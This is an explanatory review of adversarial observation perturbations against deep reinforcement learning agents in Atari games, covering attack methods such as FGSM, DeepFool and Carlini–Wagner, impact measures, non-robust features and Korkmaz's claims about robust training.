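# Unstable Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies, and Whether Robust Training Removes or Moves Them

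## Atari agents, their observations and the perturbations used to test them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the network receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, became a standard test of the method because a computer can run them quickly and the score supplies the reward. Agents that learn from the screen alone have played many of these games better than people for about a decade.

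Changes to the image too small for a spectator to see can make the same agents fail. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that won all 50 of its test games of Pong by 21 points to 0. They then altered each pixel the network received by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a single grey level, using a short search at every step to find the changes most likely to change the network's choice of action. The agent lost all 50 games by 21 points to 0. The same attack cut a Freeway agent's score from 34 points to 0 and a BankHeist agent's from about 1,308 to 56.

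Robust training adds a penalty or an adversary to keep the agent's actions the same under such changes, and it can restore most of these scores. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that it moves rather than removes the directions in pixel space along which a small step changes the agent's decisions. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from Korkmaz.

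### From rewards to Q-values

The usual mathematical model of such a game is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a point scored 100 steps from now is worth about 37% of a point scored immediately. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

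A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. One way to find a good policy is to learn Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. Optimal Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Q-learning uses this condition as a training rule. After each step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from the observed reward and next state, then moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards it.

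A trained agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value. The action gap, which is the difference between the two highest Q-values, determines how far the estimates have to shift before the agent chooses a different action.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes images as input and estimates the Q-values of all actions in one pass. Nearly every agent relevant here uses two later refinements, double DQN and a dueling network. Plain Q-learning tends to overestimate Q-values, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually one that happens to be too high. Double DQN counters this by choosing the next action with the current network and taking that action's value from an older copy. A dueling network splits the last layers into one branch for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each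 action over the average, then adds the two to get Q-values. Since the state value is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value, so a perturbation can change a dueling agent's decision only through the advantage branch.

Korkmaz uses double DQN agents with dueling heads, as do Zhang and colleagues, so their results are easier to compare with each other than most in this field.

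### The games and what the network sees

Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator with an interface for learning programs. It gives the agent a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and a reward based on the score, as *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. The joystick and its one button allow up to 18 actions, though many games use fewer.

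Four games carry most of the comparison between ordinary and robust agents:

- In Pong the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past a computer opponent. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the reported score is the difference, so it runs from -21 to 21.
- In Freeway the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing within a fixed time of a little over two minutes. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back.
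- In BankHeist the player drives a getaway car through a maze of streets, robs banks, avoids police cars and has to watch the fuel.
- In RoadRunner the player steers the cartoon bird along a road, picks up seed, and keeps clear of trucks and of the coyote behind.

The usual pipeline converts each screen image to greyscale, shrinks it and keeps a square of 84 by 84 pixels, which gives the network 7,056 numbers per image. A single image cannot show which way the ball in Pong is travelling, which breaks the Markov assumption, so the pipeline usually stacks the last four processed images into one input. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the rest of a typical set-up. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats it in between. Each processed image is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two successive frames, which reduces flicker.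 An episode ends when the game ends or after 30 minutes of play.

Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents without stacking frames, so their perturbations act on one image instead of the usual four. This difference affects the arithmetic below.

Training usually clips rewards as well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DQN counts any gain as +1 and any loss as -1 because score scales differ widely between games. A Q-value in BankHeist therefore estimates future clipped rewards rather than points, although researchers report the agent's performance in points.

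Atari games are deterministic, and *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) notes that an episode restarted from the same seed would unfold identically. Experimenters add randomness, for example with "sticky actions", where the emulator ignores the agent's new choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action. Two runs of the same policy can then pass through different states, so any measurement taken over a whole run varies even though the policy is unchanged.

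### The size of a perturbation

Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and most agents receive them divided by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1. A perturbation is a list of small numbers η₁, η₂ and so on, one for each pixel value in the input. Researchers measure its size in two main ways:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |ηᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary length of the list taken as a vector, √(η₁² + η₂² + …).

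The perturbation budget, written ε, caps one of these norms. The most common budget in Atari work is 1/255 in the l-infinity norm, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent.

If each of an image's 7,056 pixels changes by exactly 1/255, the perturbation has an l∞ norm of 1/255 and an l2 norm of √7,056 × 1/255 = 84/255, or about 0.33. For a stack of four images, which has 28,224 values, the l2 norm doubles to about 0.66. However, an l2 budget of 0.33 also allows an attacker to change only one pixel by 84 grey levels, which makes a visible dot. An l∞ budget of 1/255 doesn't allow this, so two papers whose budgets match under this conversion have still tested different sets of images.

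### What an attacker may change

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on such agents by what they alter: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. The work discussed here alters only the observations. In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, when the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent another image ν(s) from within the perturbation budget. The agent acts on ν(s), but the game continues from s. In Pong, for example, the perturbation doesn't move the ball, so it can lose the agent points only by changing its actions. After a few seconds, those changed actions have put the paddle somewhere it would not otherwise have been, so an attacked run visits screens that a clean run does not.

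Korkmaz (2023) objects in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that the usual attacker needs access to the agent's perception system and training details, and the ability to rewrite the agent's observations in real time with heavy computation. This is a fair objection to the attack's realism, but it matters less if the aim is to find where a network is sensitive, because that aim calls for the worst case within the budget.

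### Impact

In image classification a changed label is an error. A game offers no such test. As Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, points out, nobody has labelled the correct action for each state, so an action that changes under a perturbation need not be a worse one. The final score is the only objective yardstick, and scores in different games are on different scales. Korkmaz therefore reports impact, the share of the attainable score that the agent loses:

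impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

If a Pong agent's score drops from a clean 21 to −19.4 when compression artefacts blur the fine detail of its input, it loses 40.4 points out of a possible 42, since the minimum score is −21. The impact is therefore 0.962, which matches the figure in Korkmaz's 2023 results. An agent that fell only to a draw, with a score of 0, would have an impact of 0.5. In Korkmaz's 2022 experiments, random noise of the same l2 length as the computed perturbations had impacts between 0.03 and 0.08 across six games.

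The two papers define the minimum score differently. The 2023 paper uses a fixed minimum for each game. The 2022 paper uses the score of an agent that takes the worst possible action in every state, which in games other than Pong can be higher than the game's true minimum. A higher minimum shrinks the denominator, so the same loss of points looks larger.

Impact also doesn't show the clean score an agent started from. If two Freeway agents both score 17 under attack, but one has a clean score of 34 and the other 30, their impacts are 0.50 and 0.43 with a minimum score of 0. The second agent therefore looks more robust, although both play equally badly under attack. Robust training often changes the clean score, so comparisons between robust and ordinary agents need the raw scores next to the impacts. The error bars differ too, because Korkmaz averages ten episodes and gives the standard error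 of the mean, while Zhang and colleagues average fifty and give the standard deviation, which is much larger for the same scatter.

### The attacks of 2017

Two groups independently showed in 2017 that Atari agents have this weakness. In the broader study, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). TRPO and A3C learn a probability for each action directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

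Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a technique from image classification that takes little computation. It computes how a loss J would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation is η = ε · sign(∇J). The loss measures how far the policy's output is from full confidence in its own preferred action, so raising it pushes the network away from that action. A greedy DQN agent gives no usable gradient, because its choice stays the same under almost every tiny change of input. Huang and colleagues therefore converted its Q-values into smooth probabilities to compute the perturbation, but still let the agent play greedily.

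In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level, so it disappears if the image is converted back to 8 bits. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the program, because a screen or an ordinary image file could not carry so small a change. The result is better evidence about the network than about practical danger. DQN agents were more susceptible than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

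Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the l1 norm of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes, to the total produced by changing every input value by ε. With ε at 0.001 and 28,224 input values, this total is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. These concentrated changes did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong frame, the attack added a false ball below the real one.

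An attacker could lower a policy's score without access to its network, by computing perturbations on another policy for the same game. The loss was smaller when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms, but it was still significant in most games.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on one A3C agent playing Pong, with a smaller input of 42 by 42 pixels. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02 for each pixel hardly affected the agent, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower levels (the paper tested 0.001 and 0.005). In L2 norm, the random noise was more than eleven times as large as the smaller FGSM perturbation. Noise up to 0.05 did ruin the agent's play, but noise that is never negative also brightens the whole picture, which may account for some of the damage.

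Kos and Song then tested how often the attacker has to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, so a direction that disrupted the policy on one frame still disrupted it on the frames just after. Those frames are nearly identical, so this result is weak evidence about states far apart in the game. Attacking only when the agent's value estimate was high, about 120 times per episode, was much more effective than attacking about 125 times per episode without regard to that estimate.

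Their last experiment bears most directly on robust training. They let the agent continue learning under noise or FGSM perturbations, and afterwards it withstood FGSM, including perturbations larger than those used in retraining. They warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. They also mapped the agent's decisions around a single frame, using the FGSM direction as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. Before retraining, the map was a patchwork of different actions. After retraining, although the agent now withstood FGSM, the map was no smoother and, if anything, looked more fragmented, even when they merged actions that have the same effect in Pong. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one frame and one kind of agent. A3C also chooses actions partly at random, so a map built from seven samples per point will have some speckle whatever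 the network has learned.

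## How a small change to the image flips an action

Kos and Song's maps of the images around a single Pong frame are divided into patches, and the agent takes the same action throughout each patch. The border between two patches is a decision boundary. For a greedy agent, the boundary between actions a and b consists of the images for which Q(s, a) and Q(s, b) tie for the highest Q-value. The margin of a state is the distance from its image to the nearest boundary, measured in the same norm as the perturbation budget. A perturbation changes the action only if it moves the image across a boundary, so an agent is vulnerable at a state when the margin is smaller than the budget.

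The margin, unlike the action gap, is a distance in pixel values. The two are linked by how steeply the Q-values change with the image.

### The smallest step in the linear case

Suppose that each Q-value is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let a be the agent's choice, b a rival action and g the gap between their Q-values. Let d be the list of b's weights minus a's weights, which in this case is also the difference between the gradients of the two Q-values. A perturbation η changes the gap from g to

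g − d·η

where d·η multiplies each pixel's change by its entry in d and adds up the results. The agent switches to b once d·η exceeds g. The size of the smallest η that reaches the boundary depends on the norm:

- Under an l2 budget, d·η is largest when η points along d, and it then equals ‖d‖₂ · ‖η‖₂. The smallest step is g / ‖d‖₂.
- Under an l-infinity budget ε, each pixel adds most when it moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its entry in d. The total is then ε · ‖d‖₁, so the smallest step is g / ‖d‖₁.

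*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derived both formulas for image classifiers, using class scores in place of Q-values. When there are several rival actions, the nearest boundary belongs to the one with the smallest ratio. This may not be the action with the second-highest Q-value, because the boundary of an action with a lower Q-value can be closer in pixel space if that Q-value rises more steeply.

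If an image has 7,056 pixels, every entry of d is 0.01 or −0.01, and the gap is 0.2, then the l1 norm of d is 70.56 and the margin is 0.2 / 70.56, or about 0.72 of a grey level per pixel. An attacker who moves each pixel by a full grey level (1/255) with the right sign shifts the gap by 0.28 and flips the action. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 1/255 × √7,056, or about 0.003. The gap is about 61 times as large, so a random-sign change would have to be about 61 grey levels per pixel to flip the action even one time in six.

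The chosen change is 84 times as effective as the random one here. This is the square root of the number of pixels, the largest advantage an attacker can have. In general the advantage is ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂, so if only 100 pixels had any weight, it would be at most 10. A large image therefore helps an attacker only as far as the network spreads its sensitivity over many pixels.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic to argue that neural networks in general are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. If n weights have an average magnitude of m, changing each pixel by at most ε can change the output by up to εmn, which grows with n. However, the argument does not account for the size of the gap. If the gap also grew in proportion to n, the margin would stay the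 same. The arithmetic is therefore a better explanation of why chosen changes have more effect than random ones than of why margins are small.

Their experiments with noise support the first of these points. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed with FGSM. Training on images with random changes of the same size lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise almost never contains enough of the harmful direction for the network to learn from it.

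Many deep networks are piecewise linear rather than linear, and Huang and colleagues justified using FGSM on Atari policies by noting that the pieces are often surprisingly large. For such a network, d becomes the difference between the gradients of the two Q-values at the current image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on image classifiers and found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear pieces, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict form of Goodfellow and colleagues' premise. The formulas can still be useful approximations if the slope changes little from one piece to the next, but their accuracy has to be measured for each network.

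### What the attack methods compute

Some methods limit the size of the perturbation and search for the most harmful one within that limit. Others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the action.

FGSM belongs to the fixed-budget group. For a DQN agent, its loss J is −log π(a), where π(a) is the softmax probability of the agent's own choice a. At a softmax temperature of 1, the gradient of this loss is

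∇J = Σ π(b) · (∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, a))

with the sum over the rivals b. If there are only two actions, the signs of ∇J match those of d, and FGSM gives exactly the linear solution for an l-infinity budget. With more actions, it follows a blend of directions in which the likeliest rivals count most, and this blend may miss the nearest boundary. FGSM also spends the whole budget, even where a tenth of it would do. For an l2 budget, the step runs along the gradient itself instead of its signs.

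Iterated methods take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each:

s′ ← clip( s′ + α · sign(∇J(s′)) )

Here s′ is the current perturbed image, α is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of attack to beat their Pong agent. Korkmaz also uses a version with Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one and computes the gradient at the point that momentum leads to.

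In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much such a search can miss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse perturbations, although isolated ones could still exist. The perturbed images were far apart, typically at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, and some harmful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. A single image can therefore have many harmful directions, of which an attack returns one.

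The minimum-distance methods estimate the margin itself. DeepFool does this by applying the linear formula repeatedly until the output changes. At each step, it computes the gradients at the current image, finds the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient difference, and moves the image to where the boundary would be if the network were linear. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image over the boundary. Across six image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations were between 3.5 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's in l2 norm. The comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the l-infinity norm and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

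DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) showed that DeepFool's perturbations often meet it at other angles. This affects any study that uses DeepFool to find a direction, because a perturbation can be nearly as short as possible and still point somewhat away from the shortest path.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement that the output change with a penalty, so that a standard optimiser can handle it. Their version aims at a chosen class. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, also give the form that accepts any change, which in terms of Q-values is:

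minimise ‖η‖₂² + c · max( Q(s+η, a) − max Q(s+η, b), −κ )

The inner maximum is over the rival actions b. The difference of Q-values is positive while the original action a has the highest Q-value, and negative once a rival's is higher. The constant κ sets how much higher the rival's Q-value must be before the penalty stops falling. The search aims for the boundary when κ is 0 and goes past it when κ is larger. The constant c weighs the penalty against the length of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still changes the output. In 70% of the cases they tested, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

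The elastic-net method of Chen and colleagues adds a term, β · ‖η‖₁, to the Carlini and Wagner objective. After each step, the algorithm resets every pixel that has changed by β or less and shrinks the other changes by β, so the final perturbation alters fewer pixels. Elastic-net perturbations also transferred well between networks. On handwritten digits, those computed on an undefended network fooled a defended one almost 99% of the time.

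All the minimum-distance methods give an upper bound on the margin. The true margin may be smaller, and a failed search does not show that a decision is safe.

### From a changed action to a lost game

Changing an agent's action in a game often does no harm. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two moments from a run of Pong. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball is about to reach the paddle, a perturbation changes the agent's move from up to down, and the agent misses the ball.

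If the Q-values are accurate, the gap between those of a and b is the discounted reward the agent loses by taking b once and playing optimally afterwards. The flip in the worked example loses 0.2, or a fifth of a point in Pong. Over a whole attacked run, the expected loss is the discounted sum of these gaps at the states the agent passes through, so many small losses can still add up to a lost game. But a minimum-distance attack tends to pick flips that lose little reward, because a small gap makes for a small margin.

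Lin and colleagues altered the image to push the agent towards its least preferred action, rather than the alternative closest to being chosen. They did this only at steps where the softmax probabilities of the most and least preferred actions differed by more than a threshold. They tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games, changing each pixel by at most about 1.8 grey levels. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

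Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this rule considers only the current step. The objection is stronger for A3C than for DQN, because A3C's action probabilities include no estimate of later reward. DQN's Q-values do, but only for the case where the agent is not attacked again. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict the next few states, used it to simulate every short sequence of forced actions, and attacked only if the model predicted enough damage from one of them. In a driving simulator, they measured damage by the car's distance from the centre of the road. In one run, the model predicted too little damage from any sequence at step 36, but at step 64 it predicted that one sequence would cause serious damage three steps later.

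Attacking one step was enough in the driving simulator, and attacking two was enough in Pong and in Breakout, a brick-breaking game. These figures are not directly comparable with the quarter of all steps that Lin and colleagues needed, because two bad moves can make a Pong agent miss a ball but cannot make it lose 21 points. Still, both results indicate that the damage depends heavily on a minority of states.

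Later work mostly builds on this. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a state as critical if replacing the agent's action there with a random one significantly lowers performance, a test that needs neither gradients nor Q-values. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that also steers the agent towards states where it is vulnerable. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that uses past observations to coordinate perturbations over time. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) explains why, in general, timing and coordination matter. An attack on the observations in effect replaces the agent's policy with another one, so the worst attack is the one whose replacement policy has the lowest return. Choosing the flip that looks most harmful at each state separately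 may not find that attack.

Perturbations that flip actions can differ greatly in how much they lower the agent's score. In the game James Bond, when Korkmaz computed a new elastic-net perturbation at every state, the impact was 0.098, within the error of the 0.038 that random noise caused. A single perturbation, computed at one state and added to every image of another run, had an impact of 0.612. According to Korkmaz, the new perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different states, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

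### Two definitions of an unstable direction

In 2022, Korkmaz considered two ways to define an unstable direction. Under the action-based definition, a direction v is unstable for a policy at a state s if, for some small ε, the agent prefers a different action at s + εv than at s, while a random direction of the same length leaves the action unchanged with high probability. The experimenter generates the random direction by sampling a number from a normal distribution for each pixel, then rescaling the resulting vector to the length of v.

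The return-based definition looks at a whole run. Let R be the total discounted reward. The direction v is unstable if there is an ε for which

expected R when the agent acts on s + εv at every step ≪ expected R in a clean run

while a random direction of the same length leaves the expected R about the same. Korkmaz adopted this version, which ignores harmless flips.

Both definitions need the random control because, without it, every direction tested would seem unstable in a policy that fails under any noise of a given size. The control restricts the definitions to directions that do much more harm than their length alone would explain.

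The action-based and return-based definitions can give different results when a state has two equally good actions. In Pong, for example, some joystick actions move the paddle in the same way. Suppose the network's Q-values for two of them differ by 0.001 through estimation error, with d as in the worked example. A chosen change of about 0.004 of a grey level per pixel flips the action. A random change of that size moves the gap by only about 1/84 of what is needed, so the control holds and the action-based definition counts the direction as unstable. At a full grey level per pixel, random signs flip the same action about 38% of the time, so the control fails and the direction no longer counts. The action-based result therefore depends on ε, which the definition specifies only as "some small" value. The return-based definition does not count these flips at any ε, because they do not reduce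 the return.

The return-based definition has its own weaknesses. It sets no threshold for "much less" or "about the same", and testing a direction takes many complete runs. It also adds the same v at every step, so it describes the policy as a whole and can miss a direction that does harm only in a rare kind of state.

Korkmaz proved that such directions exist for a linear policy under certain conditions. The weight vectors of the actions must have similar lengths and not be too strongly correlated, and the gaps in the states that matter must lie between two positive constants. There must also be an action b that earns nothing in many states where the best action earns a reward. Adding enough of b's weight vector to every image then makes the agent choose b in all of those states. When there are many pixels, a random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to every weight vector,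 so adding it changes almost nothing. But the required length grows with the largest gap, and the proof doesn't show that the change to the image is too small to see.

In 2024 Korkmaz defined the direction at a single state again, this time through Q-values. For a step of length ε, v is the direction that maximises

max Q(s+εv, b) − Q(s+εv, a)

where a is the action the agent chose on the clean image and the maximum is over all actions b. The expression measures how far the original choice falls behind the best one. It involves neither the return nor a random control. If the margin at s is larger than ε, the original action stays on top whichever way the image moves, the expression is zero in every direction, and the definition singles out none of them. In practice Korkmaz uses the gradient ∇J at the clean image as an approximation, and that gradient nearly always points somewhere, even when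 no perturbation within the budget can change the action. Finding such a gradient direction is therefore not enough to show that the agent's decisions are unstable along it.

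## Non-robust features: a property of the game or of the network?

A policy may be unstable along some direction because of the game's images or because of the network. The images may contain faint patterns that help an agent choose good actions but that a small perturbation can reverse. Alternatively, the network may react to tiny changes that carry no information about the game. The difference matters for robust training because training changes only the network, so it can fix the second problem but leaves the patterns in the images.

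### Faint patterns that predict a label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that for image classifiers much of the cause lies in the images. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguished:

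- A useful feature correlates with the label, so the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A robust feature stays useful under the worst perturbation. For each image, take the smallest value of y · f(x + η) over all η within the budget. The average of these values is still above zero.
- A non-robust feature is useful, but its worst-case average is negative, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

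A feature can be useful even if it is too faint to see. Suppose images of one class are, on average, half a grey level brighter than normal at certain pixels and half a grey level darker at the rest, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Suppose each of the 7,056 pixels also varies independently by about 20 grey levels for other reasons. Nobody could see the pattern, but a network that averages all the pixels with the right signs reduces the variation to 20/84, or about 0.24 of a grey level, and identifies the class correctly about 98% of the time. An attacker who moves every pixel by one grey level against the pattern changes the signed average from +0.5 to −0.5, and the network is then wrong about 98% of the time.

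Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and perturbed each one until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The labels looked random to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

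In a harder version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would give wrong answers. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial perturbations work this way. They cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that fools a classifier with perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful.

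How useful the features are also depends on the learning method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that use no labels. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the raw images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. None of the four methods was reinforcement learning, so the usefulness of non-robust features to a game-playing agent would have to be tested separately.

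### What replaces the label in a game

Ilyas and colleagues' definition relies on a correct label for each image, but states in a game have no such labels. The closest substitute is the best action. For an action a, the label y could be +1 in states where a is among the best actions and −1 elsewhere, with the average taken over the states the agent visits.

Defining non-robust features for a game raises difficulties that classification doesn't have. Identifying the best action requires the optimal Q-values, which nobody knows for an Atari game. Any average over states also depends on the policy, since an agent that acts differently sees different screens. Some wrong actions lose a point and others don't affect the score, so a sensible definition would weight each state by how much a mistake there loses. Korkmaz applies the term to games without giving such a definition and infers the features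 from how agents behave under perturbation.

A non-robust feature is therefore a pattern in the images that helps with the decision and exists whether or not any particular network uses it, whereas an unstable direction is a property of a trained policy. A policy that relies on a non-robust feature will have an unstable direction, but Nakkiran's construction shows that instability can also arise without a useful feature.

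Visible shortcuts are a separate case. If a Pong agent positioned its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, it would be relying on something that predicts the right move but isn't the reason the move is right. This feature is robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because a change of one grey level can't hide a paddle, but the agent would fail if the opponent played differently.

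### The argument that the features belong to the games

In 2022, Korkmaz argued that non-robust features are part of the training environments. The argument has four premises:

1. Training for reward, like training for accuracy, gives a network no reason to ignore a useful pattern because it is fragile.
2. A direction computed at one state lowers the agent's score when added to every image of another run, while random noise of the same length does not.
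3. In several games, such a direction pushes the agent's decisions in many different states towards one action. The policy therefore seems to use the pattern as a sign that this action is right.
4. Directions computed in one game also do harm in other games, and to agents with other training algorithms and architectures.

Korkmaz concluded that non-robust features do not depend on the state, game, algorithm or architecture, and so come from the learning environment.

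The experiments behind the second and fourth premises used double DQN agents in six games. Korkmaz computed directions with the elastic-net method and the Carlini and Wagner method, then rescaled every perturbation to a fixed l2 length at which random Gaussian noise had little effect. In the first of three main settings, the attacker computes a new direction at every state. In the second, the attacker computes one direction at a random state of one run and adds it to every image of a different run. In the third, the single direction comes from a different game.

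The table gives the impacts that Korkmaz reported, as averages over ten episodes.

| Direction | Method | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New at every state | Elastic-net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| New at every state | Carlini–Wagner | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| One, same game | Elastic-net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
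| One, same game | Carlini–Wagner | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
| One, other game | Elastic-net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| One, other game | Carlini–Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Random noise | Gaussian | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, a single direction did more harm than noise in every game, even when the direction came from another game. The evidence is weakest for TimePilot, where the cross-game impact was 0.312 with a standard error of 0.118.

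The Carlini and Wagner results are much more mixed, with only six of the twelve single-direction results clearly above noise. Directions carried from another game into BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot did no more harm than noise. Even when the direction came from the same game, the impacts in BankHeist (0.118) and JamesBond (0.019) were within the error of the noise result, and the one in TimePilot (0.228, with a standard error of 0.097) is doubtful.

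If directions transferred because the games share features, transfer should depend less on how the attacker computed the directions. Elastic-net perturbations alter fewer pixels, so at a fixed l2 length they must change each of those pixels more. Such a perturbation may act partly like a small object on the screen, as the false ball did in the Pong attack of Huang and colleagues. Gaussian noise doesn't control for this because it spreads its changes over the whole image. A better control would shuffle the elastic-net perturbation's values among the pixels, keeping both the length and the number of changed pixels.

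### Independent tests of a single perturbation

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested single perturbations independently, but their aim was an attack fast enough to run during play, which rules out computing a new perturbation for every frame. They recorded one episode and kept the states where the agent's preferences among actions varied most. They went through these states repeatedly, and whenever the current perturbation failed to change the action, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would. They stopped when the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the states, or when they reached a limit on the number of passes.

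They applied the result in Pong, Breakout and Freeway to DQN agents and to PPO and A2C agents, which learn action probabilities directly. At a budget of 0.004 per pixel, about one grey level, the strongest version cut the return by more than half in every combination of game and algorithm. At 0.01, it reduced the return to the minimum in nearly all of them, while random noise of the same size caused no significant drop. A stricter version, which adds the same pattern to all four stacked frames, still lowered a DQN agent's score in Pong from 21 to −19.8.

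These results support Korkmaz's second premise, with a cleaner perturbation budget and more algorithms. They don't show that a direction from a single state is enough, because Tekgul and Marchal fitted theirs to many states. They also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve features. In Atari games, successive screens are highly correlated and episodes look much alike, so a perturbation that works on some screens is likely to work on the rest.

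To check this, they tried a simpler attack that averages the gradients of a few inputs on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. It fooled a classifier on at most 30% of the images, while a perturbation built with DeepFool had fooled 78% in earlier work. Some of the transfer between states of a game may therefore occur because the states look similar.

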